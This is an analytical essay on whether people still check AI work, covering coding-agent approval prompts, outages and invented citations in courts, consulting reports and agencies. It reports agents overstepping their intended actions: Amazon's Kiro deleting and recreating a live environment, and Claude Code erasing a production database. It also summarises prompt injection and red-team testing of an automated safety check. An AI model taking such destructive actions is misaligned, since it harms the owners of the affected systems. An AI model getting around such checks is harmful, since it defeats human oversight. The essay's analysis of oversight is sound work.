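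In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

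Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, a beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures less favorably, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

A rising interruption rate does not show that users are catching more errors, because they interrupt for several reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and some of those corrections must have stopped real mistakes. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt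 harder work, which needs more steering.

Two other figures in the study fit the optimistic interpretation less well. Among customers who had built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. That is a good explanation, but it still means that the work that is hardest to check gets less supervision. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, with interventions falling from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct.

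By August 2026 Anthropic had become much less confident in step-by-step approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work, which suggests that they do push back when a decision seems worth their time.

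### A test with planted commands

To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic measured how often they approved a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

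The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this study, keeping a person as a second line of defence behind the automated check added almost nothing. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through. Their attention also wore out as a session went on, and they refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

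Anthropic ran this study on its own product and benefits if customers trust the result. By its own count, business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review). The testers also worked in a mock environment, where deleting a file would have done no harm, and people guarding their own company's systems are probably more careful. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

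People let through 910 dangerous commands and the automated check let through 116, a gap too wide for these doubts to close easily. An agent under the automated check would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. If programmers protecting their own work caught half of the dangerous commands instead of a seventh, the agent would still have to attempt about four and a half times as many. Longer unsupervised runs could in principle produce such an increase, but a 25 per cent rise in completed changes is far smaller.

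Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work.

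On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the standard setting for individual and small-team customers.

### Normalized deviance or better supervision

Several months earlier, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had accused the industry of drifting. Willison (2025) quotes his argument at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger applies Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch to companies that let AI systems take consequential actions based on unreliable output. He argues that usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human oversight, "because 'it worked last time'", and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

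His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Past success is a particularly poor guide here because an attacker, unlike a faulty O-ring, may wait for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Willison shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care before an attack does enough economic harm to make headlines.

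Similar complaints about software firms predate coding agents. In *Normalization of deviance*, Luu (2015) used stories from his career to argue that the industry had long overlooked warning signs and tolerated poor practice. Agents may have sped up a drift that was already under way.

The approval figures don't show whether Rehberger or Anthropic is right, because automatic approvals would rise whether good results had lulled users or taught them where the agent is reliable. The test with planted commands is better evidence, and it supports Rehberger in one respect, since repetition made people worse at spotting danger, at least within a session. Anthropic itself now writes that many users click through prompts reflexively. It also makes the more hopeful claim that experienced users watch the work as a whole and step in at the right moments. That claim is still untested, because nobody has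 planted a fault in experienced users' work to see whether they interrupt.

Still, Anthropic did not quite repeat NASA's mistake when it dropped the prompts, because it looked for failures instead of relying on past success. It found that the existing safeguard missed most of them and replaced it with one that missed fewer. The result is mixed by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because the change followed new safety information but Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from it.

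Replacing approval prompts with an automated check improves validation. A firm that relied on the prompts had no idea how much the human reviewer caught. It now has an estimated miss rate, which it can compare with other products and try to reduce. It can also use test results to improve the check, which it can't do with a tired programmer's attention. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples of misbehaviour, and Anthropic used the results to cut the miss rate on those examples from 12 to 7 per cent.

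A measured check can still create false confidence if people misread the measurement. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, and with the automated check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. This is not strong evidence for the check, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average without it. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, while a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

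Replacing human review with automated checks also has drawbacks. When thousands of firms depend on the same check, a command that gets past it at one firm will probably get past it at the others. Kroll and colleagues warn about this kind of shared failure. Human reviewers make mistakes more often, but their mistakes are more scattered. A person who approves an action can also be held accountable for it. Seemann imagines a programmer who tells a judge that the AI wrote the bug, and the judge replies that the programmer signed off on the release. If nobody reviews the individual steps, the programmer is signing off on work they never saw.

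### Reading the code itself

The tests above concern commands, such as one that deletes a directory. A safe command can still install a program that calculates tax wrongly. Someone has to read the code or test the program to catch that error, and there is less evidence on whether people do.

Some programmers have deliberately stopped reading the code their agents write. Seemann quotes Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known book *Clean Code* and announced in July 2026 that he did not read anything his agents wrote. Martin used automated tests and quality measures instead, though Seemann notes that he has since moved away from part of that set-up. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct, but came to think the question unfair because reviewers have always missed faults. He argues that an automated process need only be better than the human one, and does not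 claim that it already is. He also warns that the most common failure in testing is to omit a test because nobody thought of it, and that the results do not show the omission.

Others seem to have stopped reading without deciding to. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that colleagues had become so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, which the debugging company Undo ran in July and August 2026. The leaders estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. They said their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing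 code, and 79 per cent of the leaders said releases were no faster than before AI. Undo sells debugging tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results, and few managers can know what share of code their teams understand.

The case of Alexey Grigorev, the developer in Nolan's headline, shows that the low stakes of coding depend on what the code can reach. He was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as disposable and erased the database holding years of course material. Amazon's support staff helped him recover it. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and, by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, had removed the checks that should have prevented the loss. An error in a draft of the site would have done little harm, but the same permissions covered both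 the draft and the only live copy.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon had a similar but larger problem with its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing arm, let Kiro change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times, which Orosz quotes, reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter.

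In February 2026 Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. Somebody had given a role the wrong access, which could have happened with any tool or none. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

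These accounts are compatible, because the engineers gave the agent too much access and the agent used it. Orosz holds the engineer responsible, just as he would blame a person, not the text editor, for deleting two lines of code. Unlike a text editor, though, an agent can delete a live system without being told to, and Orosz concedes that agents can do damage in ways developers do not expect until they have seen it happen.

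Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production. It said it did this even though the event was small, because it reviews incidents whatever their effect on customers. This is evidence against the idea that minor failures always weaken checking.

The second episode was more serious and is harder to reconstruct. In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, then asked staff to attend a review meeting. The briefing document described a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 and listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported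 that somebody had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The document also described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established".

According to the same newspaper, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need such approval. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one engineer's mistake spread so far, and said it had updated its internal guidance.

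The company clearly tightened some checks, regardless of what happened to the sign-off rule. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which Treadwell announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. This puts the extra checking where an error would do the most harm, which is more sensible than slowing every change equally.

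It is less clear whether senior engineers would catch many faults before signing off. Someone who approves dozens of AI-assisted changes a day is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, whose attention failed as the prompts accumulated. Senior engineers were already doing much of the work of fixing AI output. In a July 2025 Fastly survey cited by Nolan, nearly 30 per cent of them said that these fixes took up most of the time AI had saved them, against 17 per cent of junior engineers. Amazon has not published data on what its reviewers catch, so the restored review may be thorough or just another formality.

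Meanwhile, Amazon was pressing its engineers to use AI more. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's leadership set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Amazon had also laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and 16,000 in January. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been letting go. Roytburg weakens this argument by reporting that most of the October cuts fell on middle managers, but fewer staff and a usage target together are still a fair example of production pressure.

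Amazon was not alone in this. Orosz reports that Meta's managers consider how much each engineer uses AI when judging performance, and treat low use combined with low impact as a bad sign. At Uber, engineers who used agents most produced 52 per cent more pull requests. The chief executive took this as proof of much higher productivity, although the figure does not measure the quality of the changes.

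Quinn's broader complaint is about Amazon's safety culture, as he does not think its outages were unusually frequent or severe. He worries that the company published two rebuttals in three weeks insisting that humans were at fault, when he thinks a healthy engineering organisation would have admitted that the tool contributed and explained what it was changing. Amazon did explain some of its changes in the same statements that denied AI's role. The deleted reference is more troubling if managers removed a true finding, but they may have removed it because it was wrong, and the two versions of the document don't show who changed it or why.

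The pressure to use AI eased later in the year, mainly because of cost. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an unofficial internal leaderboard on which employees competed over how much they used AI. Some reportedly set agents to work on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon shut it down in May after the practice raised concerns about computing bills. In October the company revised its guidance for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls measures such as AI usage and lines of code "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets would raise costs and make software needlessly complex. It also says that these measures correlate well with results, and urges engineers who have not yet adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. Engineers who find that AI does not help should now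 report this as "a finding, not a failing", which gives them a way to object that the 80 per cent target alone did not.

### Outages without AI

In October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. Engadget notes that Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, so not every software failure since 2025 should be read as the work of an unsupervised agent.

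Two failures in November 2026 were even easier to misread. Roda recounts in *When nobody checks the work* that Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped every departing flight in the country for more than four hours, only three days after it had expanded an AI-powered air traffic planning system nationwide.

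Officials have not linked the stoppage to that system. A contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router began flooding the others on the air traffic network with data. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network. Microsoft's preliminary explanation is that an earlier network upgrade introduced a fault that lay dormant until a later change exposed it. The company has said that AI agents were not involved, and it has not yet published its full report.

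In both cases people made a routine change, and the existing safeguards did not detect or contain the problem. The same thing happened to Amazon's cost tracker, except that an agent was involved. Ordinary software changes cause outages, so as agents make more of the changes, they will be involved in more of the outages, even if they are no more error-prone than people. In the Undo survey, 81 per cent of respondents had had an incident in the previous six months that they linked to AI coding tools, but that figure means little without the number of incidents that followed changes made by hand. The useful comparison is failures per change, with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty. Nolan cites one rough attempt from December 2025, in which the code review company CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code. Models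 have improved a good deal since then, and most problems reviewers find never cause an outage.

### The same defaults in a vehicle company and a health company

Firms whose products can hurt people already use the automated check. Anthropic lists Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, and Garner Health, which helps patients choose doctors, among the customers that run Claude Code this way as standard. Nuro uses it across its research and engineering departments. Its agents work overnight to improve scores on the company's evaluations, and people review the finished changes in the morning. Garner Health turned it on for all 550 employees.

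This is literal carry-over, since website developers and vehicle developers use the same product with the same settings, but it does not show that either firm tests its products less. Nuro's engineers review the changes before accepting them, and a change that passes review could still go through simulation and road tests before it affects a vehicle. Much of the code in such a company never runs in a vehicle. Garner Health's staff may use the agent for billing or internal reports. Anthropic's descriptions are short customer endorsements and do not cover either firm's safety testing. To show that loose habits had spread, someone would have to find that one of these firms had dropped a safety test or accepted the agent's record on ordinary code as proof that it was safe for driving or medical software.

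Anthropic tells users that the automated check reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and that they should still review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. A company-wide default makes that advice harder to follow, because an engineer has to notice that a change is high-stakes and then choose to slow down.

In late October 2026 Anthropic began extending the default beyond programming, to most of its Claude apps for individual and small-team customers. The company says it used its findings from testing to strengthen the check across all its products, but its published results, including the study of 1,053 testers, apply specifically to Claude Code. A command that deletes a database is recognisably dangerous, but an email that sends a patient's results to the wrong family may look like any other email. The 89 per cent figure doesn't measure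 how often the check would stop such an email.

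## Invented sources in AI-written text, from newspapers to courts and government agencies

An invented reference is one of the easiest mistakes in AI-written text to catch, because a reader can usually look up a book, a study or a court case in a minute or two. When one gets into print or before a judge, somebody has skipped that check. Invented references have appeared in a newspaper supplement, a consultant's report, court filings and a drug regulator's office, so they offer a rough way to see whether people check more carefully as the stakes rise.

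### Why language models invent references

A language model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this leads to confident falsehoods even if everything in the collection is true. A model learns spelling almost perfectly because it follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, they calculate, a model at this stage should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The format of a reference hardly varies across millions of examples, but it gives no clue to who wrote a little-known paper, or when. The model can therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference with made-up contents.

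Developers then train the model further, and could teach it at that stage to admit ignorance. But most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing, because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. It made about a third as many errors but would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

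Progress since 2023 is hard to measure because researchers have set different tasks. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of the references in its short literature reviews and GPT-4 fabricated 18 per cent. Naser (2026) treats that study as the baseline in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply the one reference missing from a passage of a biomedical paper, without searching the web. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of their answers.

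That is nearly twice GPT-4's figure, but the tests differed, so it doesn't show that models have got worse. A model writing its own review can cite the papers it knows best, whereas Topaz and colleagues chose the passages, most of which had been published with a fabricated reference. In their test, the 2026 models had a lower fabrication rate than the full set of 26 models, which averaged 55.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 per cent, largely because it declined to answer about half the time.

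Models that can search the web invent sources less often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that ten such models and research agents, now one or two generations old, invented between 3 and 13 per cent of the links they cited. When the researchers gave three models a simple tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent. Software can now catch most dead links if people use it, but a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

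### A newspaper's summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a supplement called "Heat Index", with a summer reading list. More than half of the books didn't exist, though the authors named were real, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025). The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for his research and hadn't checked what it produced. King Features, the Hearst company that supplied the supplement, fired him.

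Nobody at the Sun-Times had checked it either. Victor Lim, a vice-president of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that the company had not historically reviewed inserts bought from King Features, "mainly because it's coming from a newspaper publisher" (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

The paper had not checked these supplements before AI either, but skipping the check was fairly safe then. A human writer might recommend a dull book, but inventing a list of plausible ones would have taken longer than opening a publisher's catalogue. With a chatbot, the invented list became the quickest to produce. The Sun-Times relied on King Features, which relied on Buscaglia, who relied on the chatbot.

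Readers lost at most some time looking for books that didn't exist, while the embarrassment did more harm to the paper. Melissa Bell, who runs Chicago Public Media, said it was unacceptable that the section contained errors and that readers weren't told outsiders had produced it. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports that subscribers did not have to pay for that edition. An almost harmless error can therefore give a firm a strong reason to check AI-written text if the public notices the error.

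### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department wanted an "independent assurance review", according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, and published the report on 4 July 2025. The 237-page report, which cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000), cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm, according to Newsday (2025).

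A deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) called the allegations "serious" and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day, according to emails on the department's website. In another message, she asked the firm to check every reference and asked for a "personal assurance" that somebody would verify the corrected report before the department received it. The department could have asked for the same assurance in July, but it probably assumed, as the Sun-Times did, that a reputable supplier had already done the checking.

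The corrected version, published in October, removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee but maintained that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations".

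That may be true, because the findings could rest on Deloitte's own inspection of the welfare system. But if the report could lose a dozen sources without changing its conclusions, those sources did not support them. Readers of the first version could not tell which references mattered. This is a serious fault in an assurance review, because the client is paying to know that somebody has checked.

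Fortune (2025) reported a similar problem the following month in a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada. The two cases suggest a common weakness in how Deloitte reviews its work, but its national businesses are separate member firms, and two reports are a tiny part of their output.

### Court filings

Lawyers have more reason to check their sources than newspapers or consultants do. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for what it says about the law, and the opposing side is looking for mistakes. Even so, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of invented references, a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that two lawyers had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements.

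The story spread widely, and Willison (2025) recalls predicting at the time that it would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, a prediction he now calls naive. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held 712 cases in December 2025, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

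Most of the American cases (885) involve people representing themselves, who may never have learned how to look up a case. Another 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 lawyer cases from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings reach the courts or how many invented cases pass unnoticed. Growth seems to have slowed, though. The database gained about five cases a day between December and October, while Charlotin was already seeing five or six a day in December. AI use was rising over the same months, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have fallen, possibly because of sanctions or better models. Growth may also appear slower because the courts and the one man who runs the database can't process cases any faster.

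#### Why the duty to check was not enough

Lawyers had a duty to check citations before AI, but there were seldom invented cases to catch. A lawyer who copied a citation from a colleague's memo without looking it up was breaking the rules, but the case almost certainly existed. If many lawyers did this, the habit of checking was already weak before AI, with little visible harm. This is conjecture about lawyers, though Topaz and colleagues, citing a 2015 review, point out that reference errors are common in peer-reviewed medical journals.

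Many of the lawyers involved also had few colleagues to catch their mistakes. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 114 cases and found that half of the firms had only one lawyer and another 39.5 per cent had 2 to 25. Large firms may check more, or they may file fewer of the routine cases in which these errors turn up.

Others trusted a tool sold for legal work, as the lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, did with CoCounsel. Such tools retrieve real documents before they answer, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they still produced false or unsupported material 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Some people may not realise they are relying on AI at all. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer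 generated by an internet search (the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) reproduces part of the story). A policy on chatbots would be little help in such cases, because the person thinks she is using a search engine.

The usual penalty is also modest. Among the American lawyer cases in which Vaquill found a sum of money, the median was $3,000. If checking a brief's citations takes an hour worth $300, a $3,000 fine justifies the check only if more than one unchecked brief in ten would lead to that fine. Few lawyers would put the risk that high. A fined lawyer may not even lose the case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion.

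The fine doesn't reflect the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which probably worries most lawyers more, or the losses to other people. AFP quotes a New York judge's warning that these errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side, who have to search for cases that don't exist. The client may lose the most. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a client's murder conviction contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT.

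#### Tougher sanctions and automatic checks

Some courts now impose much harsher penalties. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

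Judges are also rewarding honesty. In February 2026 another appeals court told a lawyer it would probably have given her a lighter penalty if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". Leniency for honesty is a sensible way to build a safety culture, because people are less likely to hide a mistake if they expect some credit for reporting it.

Fear of punishment works only on people who suspect that their citations might be false, so a routine check may do more good. A court could check the citations in every filing against a database before a judge reads it. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database search can find cases that don't exist and citations that lead to a different case than the one named. Subtler errors, such as a misquotation or a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument, would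 remain unless a person or program also read the opinion. Database checks would be little use against software that invents a symptom in a doctor's notes, since no public database lists what a patient said.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched an AI assistant called Elsa on 2 June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule. Staff use it for office tasks such as drafting messages, but also to summarise reports of drug side effects, review clinical trial plans and choose sites to inspect. An invented study in any of the last three tasks could affect which drugs reach patients.

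In July, CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees, three of whom said that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). "Anything that you ..." one employee told CNN. Staff also described Elsa as helpful for meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo. In June, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in Regulatory Focus that some employees considered the tool accurate and others had received wrong answers (*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*).

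The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was no different from many other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. The agency's leaders also stressed that employees did not have to use it. Neither reply addresses who checks the output when they do. In an interview reported by RAPS, Walsh said the FDA keeps Elsa off the internet for security reasons. That is understandable for an agency that holds companies' trade secrets, but it means Elsa cannot search the web to see whether a study exists.

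Three people's accounts do not establish an error rate, and they describe faulty answers rather than a drug approved because of an invented study. The employees who complained had evidently checked, since they knew the studies were fake. The FDA has since released second and third versions of Elsa, so complaints about the first may no longer apply. But the remark about not having time to double-check concerns the workload as much as the software. The agency brought in Elsa to speed up reviews, and staff lose some of the time it saves if they have to look up every study it mentions.

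### AI-drafted rules at the Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. Citing departmental records and interviews with six employees, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft such rules with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the previous December, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days.

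"We don't need the perfect rule," Zerzan said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough." That standard is reasonable for most office writing, but a loosely worded pipeline rule can get people killed. Staff also recalled the presenter describing much of a rule's preamble as "word salad" that Gemini could easily supply. An agency explains its reasons in the preamble, and judges rely on it when deciding whether a rule is lawful. The presenter was treating part of a safety rule as low-stakes writing because it looked like routine prose.

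He was not very worried about invented material because employees would proofread the drafts. Proofreading can work, but the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff over the previous year, including more than 100 lawyers. The remaining staff would have to find errors in fluent text, quickly and repeatedly. Testers in Anthropic's study had a similar task and approved most of the dangerous commands.

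The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two senior federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one dismissed it as marketing. A draft rule goes through White House review, and usually public comment, before it becomes binding, so several more readers could catch an invented source. It is unclear whether the department has since issued any rule written this way.

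### A spreading habit or separate failures

The newspaper case came two years after the court case, but it should have come first if careless checking had begun in trivial writing and spread to more serious work. People in each setting could have made the mistake on their own as soon as they had a chatbot.

The models' errors also seem independent of one another. Topaz and colleagues gave the models 50 published passages that had each contained a fabricated reference, to see whether they would produce the same one again. The models almost never did, and instead invented new references. The new titles bore little resemblance to the old ones, and the identifying numbers matched in only 0.1 per cent of cases. The problem also extends across products, and the court cases alone involve ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several tools made for lawyers.

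A false reference can spread after publication. In an earlier audit of biomedical papers, Topaz's team flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on surgery. Naser warns that authors who cite such a paper can pass on its false claims. A false claim that began with a shortcut in tidying up a manuscript could therefore become evidence in a medical decision, even if the doctors were careful in their own work.

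Of these cases, Zerzan's "good enough" comes closest to applying an office standard to safety work, but it is one official's remark about a plan. The experience of the FDA staff who spoke to CNN suggests the opposite, since they found Elsa useful for meeting notes but still did not trust it on drug studies.

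## AI note-takers in Ontario's doctors' offices

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note that goes into the patient's record. It picks out what seems to matter from the whole conversation and sorts it into the sections of a medical note, whereas dictation software just types what the doctor says. The speech recognition may get the name of a drug wrong, and the language model that writes the note may omit something the patient said or add something nobody said.

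Doctors want scribes because paperwork takes up so much of their week. OntarioMD's *AI scribes*, a guide from a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association, cites a 2023 survey in which the province's primary care doctors spent an average of 19 hours a week on administrative tasks, about 40 per cent of their time. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, also treats the scribe as an office tool. Its *Tender-20123* categorizes the scribe as software and lists its purpose as "to reduce the administrative burden on healthcare practitioners".

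That is a fair description of what the doctor gets, but for the patient the note is part of the treatment, because the next doctor relies on it to learn which drugs the patient takes and what earlier examinations found. If the note wrongly records that the first doctor found no lumps, the next may not look for any. The mistake is easy to correct on the day of the appointment but much harder to correct a year later.

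Regulators differ on how to classify scribes. A participant at a June 2026 meeting said that they generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices, according to a summary in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). In April 2025 the National Health Service in England told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

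Ontario asked vendors to bid for a place on an approved list. Doctors could buy from the listed vendors at a discount, use other products, or use none. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report published on 12 May, examined how the province picked the first 20 vendors.

Bidders first had to declare that they met certain mandatory requirements, such as security controls and the ability to produce comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points, with the sub-scores for bias and security documents included here in their parent categories:

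| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 5% | 23 |
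| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

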